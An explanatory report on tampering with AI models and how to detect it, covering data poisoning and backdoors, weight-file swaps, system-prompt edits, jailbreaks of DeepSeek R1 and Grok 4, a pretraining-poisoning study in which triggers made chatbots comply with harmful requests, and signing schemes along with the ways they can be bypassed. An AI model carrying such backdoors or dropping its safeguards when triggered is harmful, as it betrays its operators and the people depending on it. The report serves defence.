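# Detecting tampering in AI systems: built-in checks, standards and regulation

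## What counts as tampering with an AI model?

Tampering with an AI model is any unauthorised or secret change to the model, the data that shaped it, its settings or the systems that run it. Organisations use AI models to steer vehicles, read medical scans and monitor power equipment. A tampered model can behave normally for months and then give a wrong answer when the attacker chooses. Detection methods come from ordinary computer security and from research into what trained models have learned. Law and regulation also matter, because checks cost money and someone has to decide who must carry them out. One approach is embedded oversight, in which engineers design monitoring, integrity checks and access for verifiers into an AI system from the start.

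Suppose an electricity utility buys a model that takes current, voltage and temperature readings from the transformers and circuit breakers at a substation and estimates the probability that something is failing. If the estimate is above 0.5, an alarm sounds in the control room and engineers decide what to switch off. The utility has tested the model, approved it and installed it on a computer at the substation.

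### What a model is

Programmers write the model's structure, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. These operations use numbers called model weights, which nobody writes by hand. In a typical network, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Thousands to many millions of these units, arranged in layers, turn the substation's readings into a probability.

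Training sets the model's weights, which start out random. The training software runs the model on a recorded example (say, an hour of readings before a known transformer failure), measures how far the output is from the correct answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. In symbols, each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L, where L is the error, ∇L lists how steeply L changes with each weight, and η is a small step size. After many steps, the developer normally freezes the weights. Running the finished model on new data is called inference. Large language models, which produce text, are trained by the same kind of process on a far larger scale. Their operators usually add a system prompt, a standing set of written instructions that the software places before the user's text.

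In ordinary software, a rule such as "if the oil temperature exceeds 95 degrees, raise the alarm" is written in the code. A malicious exception to that rule would be another line of code, which a careful reviewer has a fair chance of finding. A trained model's readable code describes only multiplications and additions, and these are the same in a sound model and a compromised one. The difference is in the weights, each of which contributes a little to many different outputs.

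Testing every possible input is impractical. A model that takes 1,000 readings of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible inputs, a number more than 4,800 digits long. Testers can sample only a tiny fraction of them and will probably miss bad behaviour that appears on a few rare inputs.

### Where an attacker can reach it

Training data is the earliest point at which an attacker can tamper with a model. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in that data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. The simplest way is to add false examples or change the labels on real ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also describes "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker cannot control the labels and must work through the examples alone. The developer's own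 training run installs the behaviour, and every copy of the model carries it. If the developer gathers data from the public internet, the attacker need not break into anything. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

Access to the training run gives finer control. An attacker there can alter the training code, or a third-party library that the code depends on. Few developers start from nothing, so an attacker can also compromise a pre-trained model or component that others then build on, which is model poisoning. (Vassilev and colleagues use that term more broadly, for any attack in which the adversary controls the model's parameters. They describe it as most prevalent in supply chains and in federated learning, where many participants train one model by sending updates to a central server.)

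After training, a model's weights are stored in a file, which is copied from the developer to a download site and then to the customer's disk. Anyone who can write to one of those places can replace the file with a different one. The attacker then gets exactly the model they prepared, whereas an attacker who poisons the training data can't be sure the model will learn the intended behavior.

To run the model, the computer copies the weights from disk into working memory, where an intruder with deep enough access to the machine can change them. Changes made there are easier to hide because the file on disk still matches the original and a restart erases the altered copy.

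Changing the settings takes no knowledge of machine learning. Raising the substation's alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 would suppress many of its warnings without changing any weights. A language model's system prompt is similarly vulnerable, since one added sentence can steer every later answer.

Finally, an attacker can often influence a model's inputs. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input slightly so that the model misjudges it. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that vision models classified as speed limit signs. In prompt injection, someone slips instructions into the text that a language model processes, sometimes indirectly through a web page or a document. Both attacks let the attacker cause a wrong output at a chosen moment without any access to the model's internals. Strictly speaking, this is not tampering, because the model, its training data and its settings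 stay the same. The result is still the same for the engineers in the control room, because someone has deliberately kept the alarm from sounding.

### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and it fails if a rival copies the substation model's weights. Availability means that the system works when people need it, and it fails if the model's computer goes down during a storm. Integrity means that the system is free from unauthorised or secret changes, and it fails if someone tampers with the model. A loss of integrity can go unnoticed for as long as the model's outputs look plausible, unlike an outage, which is obvious within minutes.

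The properties also affect one another. A thief who copies the weights changes nothing, but can then work out which small distortion of the sensor readings would hide a fault. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks that rely on full knowledge of the system as white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the adversary has little or no such knowledge and at most sends queries and observes the answers. Gray-box attacks fall between the two.

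*AI Integrity*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), centres its threat model on the distinction between sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Suppose the substation model flagged 98% of the faults in its acceptance test. If sabotage cut that to 80%, the utility would find out by running the test again. But a subverted model could still score 98% and miss only the failure of one particular transformer on one particular day.

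NIST defines its terms slightly differently, which can confuse readers who move between documents. Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning that ruins a model's overall performance under "availability", and reserve "integrity violation" for attacks that push predictions towards the adversary's objective. Both violate integrity in the ordinary sense, since someone has changed the model without permission.

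### Three questions to ask of a model

Before relying on the substation model, the utility needs to know whether this is the model it approved, whether the approved model was clean, and whether someone is attacking it now. Each question requires a different kind of check, and skipping any of them leaves the utility open to a different attack.

An identity check compares the model in use with the one that was approved. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes. For example, malware on a maintenance contractor's laptop could replace the weights file during a routine update with one that makes the model ignore overheating in one of the utility's transformers. The utility's approval would have been sound, but it would cover only the original file.

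An origin check looks for compromise that happened before the model was approved. In this example, the attacker works at the firm that labels the vendor's training recordings. The attacker adds a faint ripple to the voltage signal in several hundred recordings of real faults and labels them "normal", so the model learns to treat the ripple as a sign of normal operation. The utility's test recordings contain no ripple, so the model passes. Anyone who can produce the ripple can then suppress the alarm.

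A runtime monitor is meant to detect attacks while the model is running. It watches inputs, internal states or outputs, and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback. Suppose an attacker takes over the device that collects sensor readings from an electrical transformer. As the transformer begins to fail, the attacker shifts the readings by amounts too small for an engineer to notice, but large enough to lower the model's output from 0.9 to 0.4.

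| Attack | Is this the approved model? | Was the approved model clean? | Is someone attacking it now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights file swapped during an update | No | Yes | No, the attacker has finished |
| Ripple planted in the training data | Yes | No | Not until the ripple arrives |
| Sensor readings altered | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every row has two reassuring answers and one bad one, so a utility that asked only one or two of the questions could miss the attack. The ripple is the most awkward case for anyone who relies on hashes, because the compromised file matches its fingerprint every day it is in service, and a strict identity check keeps the backdoor in place. Proof of a clean origin has the opposite weakness, because the model it covers may no longer be the one on the machine. A runtime monitor can stay silent when the file has been swapped or when it contains a backdoor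 that has not yet been triggered.

Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data at the time of use. The attacker in the ripple case therefore has to act twice, so a runtime monitor could detect the second act even if every earlier check missed the first.

NIST (2026) has also announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The proof supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI systems. Under that model, a system still needs checking after installation, however thorough its initial approval was.

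### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST, the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, wrote its taxonomy to give engineers, researchers and the writers of other standards one set of names for attacks on machine learning. It published the first version of these voluntary guidelines in January 2024 and the final version in March 2025.

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The substation model is predictive, as are most industrial applications by their account. They sort attacks by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be to break availability, integrity or privacy (which security engineers usually call confidentiality). For generative models they add misuse, which means getting round the developer's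 restrictions on the model. They list six capabilities for attacks on predictive models. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the data at the time of use, or may be able to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction on the attacker.

The 2025 edition also has an index that gives each attack an identifier. The planted ripple would be backdoor poisoning, NISTAML.023, and the altered sensor readings would be evasion, NISTAML.022. Presenting the edition, Vassilev said one benefit of the index was that it would help industry build products for checking compliance. That seems plausible, because compliance with a contract or regulation is easier to test if it cites a numbered attack than if it asks for "security".

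The swapped file is harder to place in NIST's taxonomy. The index has an entry for model poisoning through the supply chain, but Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. An intruder who overwrites a file, edits weights in memory or raises an alarm threshold is mostly carrying out that kind of attack. Someone drafting a requirement from this taxonomy alone would cover poisoning and evasion well but could barely address the first of the three questions. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) makes a broader criticism, that NIST's taxonomy and the comparable lists from the security organisations MITRE and OWASP each cover only part of the threat. The criticism is fair for the swapped file, although Cisco was introducing its own framework at the time.

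Modern cryptography often comes with formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out in their taxonomy that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. They add that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them. An identity check, which rests on cryptography, therefore has stronger theoretical support than a search for backdoors or a monitor for hostile inputs.

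A draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102; Hamin, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 9, 2026, and is open for comment until December 18. According to the accompanying bulletin (NIST, 2026), the draft focuses on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions through software tools, and adds an index of attacks on them alongside the general one. An agentic version of the substation model might open the circuit breakers itself, so an attacker would no longer need to fool an engineer.

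The draft's abstract uses "SI systems" where the 2025 edition had "AI systems". SI stands for "super intelligence", and only the term has changed. President Trump signed an executive order on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. By the next day, NIST's general page on the subject was titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The order defines the new term by pointing to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but in a NIST document the term now also covers systems such as a fault detector at a substation. Giella found both terms in use on the websites of the State and Energy departments,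 and California's governor has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". The order does not change statutes, so a federal law and the guidance that explains it can now use different words for the same system.

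## How often does tampering happen, and how hard is it?

Few cases of tampering with AI systems have been confirmed, and most involved simple methods. Laboratory experiments have demonstrated much more advanced ones. As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of tampering with an AI model in a power grid, hospital, aircraft or other civilian critical system. Any estimate of the risk to the substation must therefore rely on evidence from chatbots, shared model files and experiments.

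### An unauthorised change to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to users of the social network X. In May 2025 Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat reprinted, was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The new text directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and whoever added it had got round the company's review process for prompt changes.

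Users and journalists spotted the problem because the replies were public and wildly off topic. xAI did not say who was responsible, as Cheddar noted. One Grok reply blamed "some rogue employee", but that is not evidence, because a chatbot has no special access to information about who edited its prompt. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

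xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and staff a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed. The extra checks address the actual failure. Publishing the prompts helps less than it might seem to, because outsiders reading a published prompt can't tell whether it is the one Grok is running. And if the intruder had only tilted one answer in a hundred, users would have had very little to notice.

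### Malicious files on model hubs

Developers share trained models on public websites called hubs, and the most widely used hub is Hugging Face. Many of the files there use pickle, a Python format that can store program instructions alongside the model's weights. Python runs those instructions when it loads the file, so an attacker can take control of a user's computer before the model produces any output.

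In January 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two such models to Hugging Face. Each contained code that would connect the victim's computer to an attacker's. Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them because the files were packed in an unusual way and partly broken, though the malicious code would still run. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a proof of concept than a live campaign. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved its scanner.

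On May 7, 2026, another security firm, HiddenLayer, found a more ambitious attempt. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release with instructions to run a program. On Windows, that program downloaded password-stealing software. The page reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated (657 of the 667 accounts that "liked" the page had names that looked machine-generated), so the number of real victims is unknown.

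Estimates of how common such files are depend heavily on whether researchers confirm what a scanner flags. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* counts everything its scanner flagged. For *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) and Ali and Case's *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), two research teams instead ran the models in isolation, watched what they did to the computer, and confirmed the bad ones.

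| Scan | Models examined | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect AI, up to April 2025 | 4.47 million versions | "Unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis*, files from 2025 | 77,974 | 23 malicious |
| Ali and Case, uploads from March to May 2026 | 105,000 on Hugging Face | 41 malicious |
| Ali and Case, four older scanners on a subset | 10,000 | 565 flagged, 8 malicious |

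The two confirmed counts for Hugging Face come to roughly one model in 3,000. This is probably an undercount, since Ali and Case's own tool caught only five of the eight malicious models in the subset. But almost 99% of the older scanners' flags in that subset were false alarms, so Protect AI's 51,700 should not be read as a count of attacks. The Next Web (2026) came close to reading it that way in an article that called the repositories "full of malware". That description better fits ClawHub, a registry of add-on "skills" for AI agents, where an audit cited in the article found 341 malicious entries among 2,857, nearly all from one operation.

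Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 finds as real-world malware, which suggests that many of the rest were tests or demonstrations. One of the two gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine. It was online for three days and was downloaded 108 times before their tool flagged it. It was presented as a language model that would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was about 10 kilobytes, so anyone who checked its size could have become suspicious. The four older scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 finds.

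Almost all of this is ordinary malware packaged in models. The attackers wanted passwords or control of a computer, and had no evident interest in what the model would compute. The research tools look for signs such as suspicious file access and network connections. A backdoor in the weights that only changes the model's output from "fault" to "normal" causes none of these signs, so the scans can't measure how common such backdoors are.

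### Did planted text affect DeepSeek R1?

The best-known claim of real-world data poisoning concerns R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous author, publishes jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported that R1 dropped its restrictions, even without an internet connection, when a user mentioned Pliny's work and asked it to "liberate" itself. They concluded that R1's training data had included Pliny's public code repository, which held jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

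That is plausible, but they inferred it entirely from the model's answers. They cite no training records and no confirmation from DeepSeek, and they did not compare R1 with a similar model trained without the repository. The request also included an explicit instruction to drop the model's restrictions, so some of the effect may have been ordinary jailbreaking.

Around the same time, Pliny claimed a similar success against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. The Stack reported that Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched text seeded online months earlier, which would make the attack prompt injection rather than data poisoning.

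It is also unclear whether anyone meant to poison R1. Banerjee and Aarne present it as a successful attack by one person, but in a separate essay Banerjee describes a closely related case as an accident. Grok 4 had trained on posts from X that were full of Pliny's jailbreaks, and a short tag containing Pliny's name was enough to remove its safeguards. Banerjee also says he knows of no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public repositories. R1 is best treated as a probable but unconfirmed case of contaminated training data.

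### How much poison does a language model need?

Laboratory experiments avoid these doubts because the researchers plant the poison themselves. The largest such study of pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which made attacks on larger models look impractical because those models train on more text.

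Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained a passage of normal text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

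Souly and colleagues considered a backdoor to work if the model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. They measured this with perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

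With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the poison enough to stop the attack.

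Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a typical training dataset, which is well over a thousand times the share that was enough here.

Producing gibberish is a nuisance more than a danger, and the team chose it partly because it is easy to measure during pretraining. They also tested two other behaviours:

- They resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.
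- They fine-tuned two finished chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, meaning that they gave them a short round of extra training. The poisoned examples taught the chatbots to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and the model still behaved normally without the trigger.

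The main gap in the study is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. They call earlier findings on this inconclusive and state that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack. They also did not test backdoors that make an agent act maliciously in a particular setting, which might take more examples to teach. Banerjee and Aarne read the result as suggesting that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but the biggest commercial models are far larger than 13 billion parameters.

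The figure of 250 doesn't apply to the substation either. A fault detector learns from a vendor's private recordings, so the attacker's main difficulty would be getting access to them.

Other work has moved towards larger models and more harmful behaviour, mostly by altering models after pretraining. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments on 24 models in which larger ones learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly. In July 2026, TechNews reported in *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* that the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear had poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, in about an hour for less than $100. In November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) described in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and saved models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide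 dangerous answers, research shows* that researchers had also produced dangerous chatbot answers by attacking the underlying hardware.

### Neglected threat or inconvenient attack?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that the industry neglects integrity. Companies work hard on availability because outages cost them revenue. For confidentiality, the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, but there is no equivalent for integrity. Banerjee adds that developers already keep the records they would need to spot crude changes to the weights, but may be moving too fast to look at them.

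The counterargument is that attackers have easier options than poisoning training data. The Next Web lists several attacks from 2026. In March someone compromised LiteLLM, a software package that connects programs to language models, potentially exposing 500,000 credentials. In April attackers took over a tool from the password manager Bitwarden for 90 minutes and used it to search for credentials from AI coding tools. Attackers can use a stolen password immediately, whereas someone who poisons public data may wait months for the next training run without knowing whether the poison got through the developer's filters.

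An attacker can't be sure of poisoning a model just by publishing a lot of text. Russia's Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, has published millions of articles optimised for the software that gathers text for AI. Banerjee found no good evidence that training on these articles had changed any model's behaviour.

The confirmed incidents mostly support the counterargument that attackers have easier options than planting a backdoor in a model. Grok's system prompt is plain text, and the malware on Hugging Face was meant to steal credentials and gain access. An intruder with an engineer's login at the substation could raise the alarm threshold in a minute. A utility with a limited budget should therefore probably secure its accounts and settings before it looks for backdoors.

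But a stolen password can also be the first step towards tampering with a model. Unlike a stolen password, a backdoor survives a password reset and reaches every customer who installs the model. These advantages matter most to a patient attacker, such as a state, that is targeting a widely used model, so the neglect argument is strongest there. Some activists have a motive too. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who openly want to corrupt training data.

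### Why a lack of known cases is weak evidence

How much comfort to take from the absence of known backdoor attacks depends on how likely such an attack would be to come to light. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that an attacker has backdoored some industrial model. Let d be the chance that the public would have heard about it by now. If there has been no report, the updated probability is 0.2(1 − d) / (1 − 0.2d). With d at 90%, it falls to about 2%. With d at 10%, it falls only to 18%, so the silence has barely changed anything. (Poor detection is no reason to raise the estimate above 20%, though.)

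For a subtle backdoor, d is probably low. Grok's users noticed absurd replies, and security firms found malware that behaved in typical ways. In the R1 case, the person who knew what to ask had written the planted text. A careful attacker would avoid all of these giveaways. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet, and Banerjee points out that nobody hears about the most successful sabotage operations.

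Stuxnet, a computer attack widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is a precedent from outside AI. It destroyed Iranian centrifuges by subtly changing how they ran while showing their operators normal readings. If a backdoored model at the substation missed one transformer failure, the miss would look like one of the ordinary errors that fault detectors make, and the utility would have little reason to investigate further.

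## How can a user check that a model file is the one its maker released?

Swapping the weights file is the easiest attack on the substation model to detect. The vendor publishes a fingerprint of the file with a signature, and the utility checks both before it loads the model. Software companies have protected ordinary programs this way for decades. With models, the harder problems are deciding which signatures to accept and getting people to check them.

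### Hashes and signatures

The fingerprint is a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for models, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows how to control which ones. An attacker would need around 2^256 attempts to produce a malicious file with the same hash as the vendor's.

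If the vendor posts a file's hash on the download page, an intruder who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature avoids this problem. The vendor signs the file with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

One common scheme, ECDSA, uses an elliptic curve, which here means a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. A starting point G is public. The private key is a random whole number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, the sum of d copies of G. Computing Q from d is quick, but the scheme is secure only as long as computing d from Q is impractical.

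To sign a file with hash h, the vendor's software picks a fresh random number k, takes r to be the x-coordinate of kG, and computes s = (h + rd)/k. The arithmetic is modulo n, the number of points that G generates. The signature is the pair (r, s). The user's software computes the point (h/s)G + (r/s)Q. Since Q = dG, this equals ((h + rd)/s)G, which is kG, so its x-coordinate should be r. If someone has changed the file, h is different and the numbers don't match.

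A large enough quantum computer could recover d from Q, so equipment that will stay in a substation for decades needs a way to switch to a newer signature scheme.

### Signing a model stored in four files

Suppose the vendor ships the substation model as four files. Two contain weights, one contains the model's structure and alarm threshold, and one contains the numbers used to rescale raw sensor readings. An attacker could disable the alarm by changing any one of them.

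*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises vendors against signing each file separately because files from different versions can be mixed and users must collect several signatures. For example, an attacker might pair this year's weights with last year's rescaling figures, and every signature would still be valid.

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) instead puts one signature over the whole set. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation. For the substation model it would work like this:

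1. The vendor's software hashes each of the four files.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model files themselves stay the same.
4. If the vendor uses Sigstore, an open-source signing service, the software also records the signature in a public log.
5. The utility's software checks the signature, hashes the four files it received and compares the results with the manifest. It loads the model only if everything matches.

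CoSAI recommends checking a model file right after download and again just before loading it, because anyone who can write to the disk can change the file after the first check.

Hashing a fault detector's model file should take seconds at most. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, tested files the size of a large language model. Hashing 140 gigabytes during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Hashing afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read everything from disk a second time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to re-check models of a terabyte or more at every stage of their lifecycle, and proposes hashing on graphics processors. Both can be right, because hashing during a download overlaps with the transfer, while a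 later re-check takes additional time.

### A changed weight, an extra file and an old version

If an intruder changes one weight in the fourth decimal place, the file containing it gets a completely different hash and the comparison fails. If the intruder also edits the manifest to match, the manifest's signature check fails. The utility can't tell from the check whether the change matters, and a disk error triggers the same refusal as an attack.

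The intruder could instead leave the four files alone and add a fifth. All four hashes would still match, but the loading software might pick up the new file because of its name. The standard OMS tool compares complete lists, so it rejects the extra file by default. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files that are not in the manifest. The option is convenient for stray notes and logs, but if the utility used it, it would have to be sure that its software loads only the listed files.

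The check does not detect when an old version has been substituted for the current one. Suppose version 1.3 of the model often missed faults in one type of circuit breaker, and the vendor fixed this in version 1.4. An attacker who controls the download server can send the utility version 1.3 with its original signature, and it will pass every step of the check. Kliukovkin points out that a different model signed by the same vendor would pass too.

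Kliukovkin's remedy is to specify the expected model name and, where possible, version as well as the signer. The utility can also pin the hash by recording the fingerprint of the manifest it approved and refusing everything else. This is stricter than checking the vendor's signature, and the identity check requires it because the vendor may have signed dozens of models that the utility never tested. Pinning won't help the utility notice that it is missing an important update, though, and Kliukovkin leaves open how to guarantee freshness.

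An attacker can also delete the signature. If the utility's software treats a missing signature as a warning and loads the model anyway, the scheme gives no protection. Kliukovkin's design therefore prevents the model from starting if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. This lets an attacker keep the model offline, a drawback Kliukovkin accepts. At a substation, that choice is safe only if engineers have another way to detect faults while the model is not running.

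### Signing with an account

A vendor with a long-lived private key has to protect it for years, and anyone who copies it can sign anything as the vendor. Sigstore replaces the stored key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* and *Threat Model* describe the process. The vendor's engineer or automated training system logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub. The signing software creates a new key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. The software signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to the log.

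The utility then checks for an account name already set as trusted. A valid signature means that someone logged in to that account and signed these files at that time. Sigstore says explicitly that the signature does not mean the person should have had access, or that the model is any good.

The log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones unnoticed. It uses a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single root hash. Proving that an entry is in a log of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes, or roughly 30 for a billion entries. Changing any old entry changes the root hash, and outside observers keep and compare copies of it.

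If someone steals the vendor's account, they can obtain a real certificate and sign a malicious model, and the utility's check will pass. But they must leave a public log entry to do this, so a vendor that watches the log will see a signature it didn't make and can warn its customers. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) stresses that being in the log doesn't make an entry trustworthy, and that most of the benefit is lost if nobody watches. Sigstore's *Security model* makes account owners responsible for monitoring the log. Trail of Bits has been improving a free tool that monitors it automatically.

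Sigstore also recommends two-factor login but can't check whether an account uses it, because the login protocol provides no way to do so. *DiVerify* (2024) proposes requiring several independent identity checks, so that one stolen account would not be enough to sign a file falsely. According to Sigstore's *Don't Panic*, false signatures made after a theft stay in the log permanently, but users can revoke the affected files and investigators can see what the thief signed.

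These protections work less well at an isolated site. In Kliukovkin's design, networks without internet access use ordinary keys or certificates because they can't reach the public log. A substation would also learn that a model had been revoked only when someone brought in the news, so the utility should probably check the log at its head office before it sends out an update.

### Who signs and who checks

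NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge. IBM signs models in its Granite family, although IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes how Kaggle, Google's model hub, tested a prototype that signs models automatically under the uploader's account. Automatic signing at upload is easy for authors, but it would also sign a model that an insider had altered after training. CoSAI therefore wants the first signature as close to the end of training as possible.

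Signature checking has lagged behind signing. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that NVIDIA and others were signing models, but that enforcement when systems download them "remains manual". Red Hat ships a component that can check signatures before a model starts, but administrators have to label each workload it should cover. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used system for running models, and the proposal was still under review. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many users verify signatures themselves.

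The effort involved suggests that few users check. A user of NVIDIA's catalogue has to install a tool, download the model and its signature separately, fetch NVIDIA's certificate and run a command. The certificate comes from the same online service as the model, so an intruder who controlled that service might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together. A careful utility would get the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep its own copy. Signing protects users from a malicious distributor altering a model only if they check the signature, although CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates this risk.

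Users who check a file can still get a wrong result if the tool has a bug. Version 1.0.1 of the signing tool fixed a bug in which a failed check also printed that verification had passed, and reported success to any program that called the tool. A utility can guard against this with little effort by altering one bit in a spare copy of the model and confirming that its system does not load it.

### Signed originals and compressed copies

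Many users never run the file that the maker signed. To fit a language model on an ordinary computer, someone (often a hobbyist or a small firm) quantises it, storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. This changes every weights file, so the maker's signature no longer applies.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether outsiders could reproduce the files in the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face collections in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Repeating the compression and getting exactly the same file would prove that nobody had tampered with it. None of the 198 collections they could assess recorded enough information to do this. By comparison, independent rebuilders can reproduce over 96% of the software packages in the Debian operating system.

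Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four collections using only what the publisher had disclosed on the model's page, and one matched the published file. When they added just two more details, the number format for each part of the model and a compiler setting that controls rounding, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on a standard PC processor. The rounding setting matters because some processors compute a·b + c in one step and round once, while others round twice, and the tiny difference can change how the software scales a whole block of weights. In a test on one model, turning off the one-step calculation raised perplexity by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance.

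Whoever makes the compressed copy could sign it, but the signature would only show who made it, not whether they had added a backdoor. For the substation, the simplest solution is for the vendor to do any compression itself and for the utility to test and approve the exact files it will run.

### Records of how a model was made

If a vendor's training recordings contained the planted ripple, the vendor would unknowingly sign a poisoned model, and the signature would still be valid. Several kinds of record are meant to document what happened before the model was signed.

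SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for describing how software was built. The build system itself produces a signed statement of what it ran and which inputs it used. In October 2023 Google proposed treating a training run as a build, with the training data as one of its inputs. If the labelling firm turned out to be compromised, the vendor could then find every model trained on its recordings. Google acknowledged that SLSA needed more work before it could describe datasets and pre-trained models. Two years later CoSAI still listed signed provenance as a future feature of the OMS tool.

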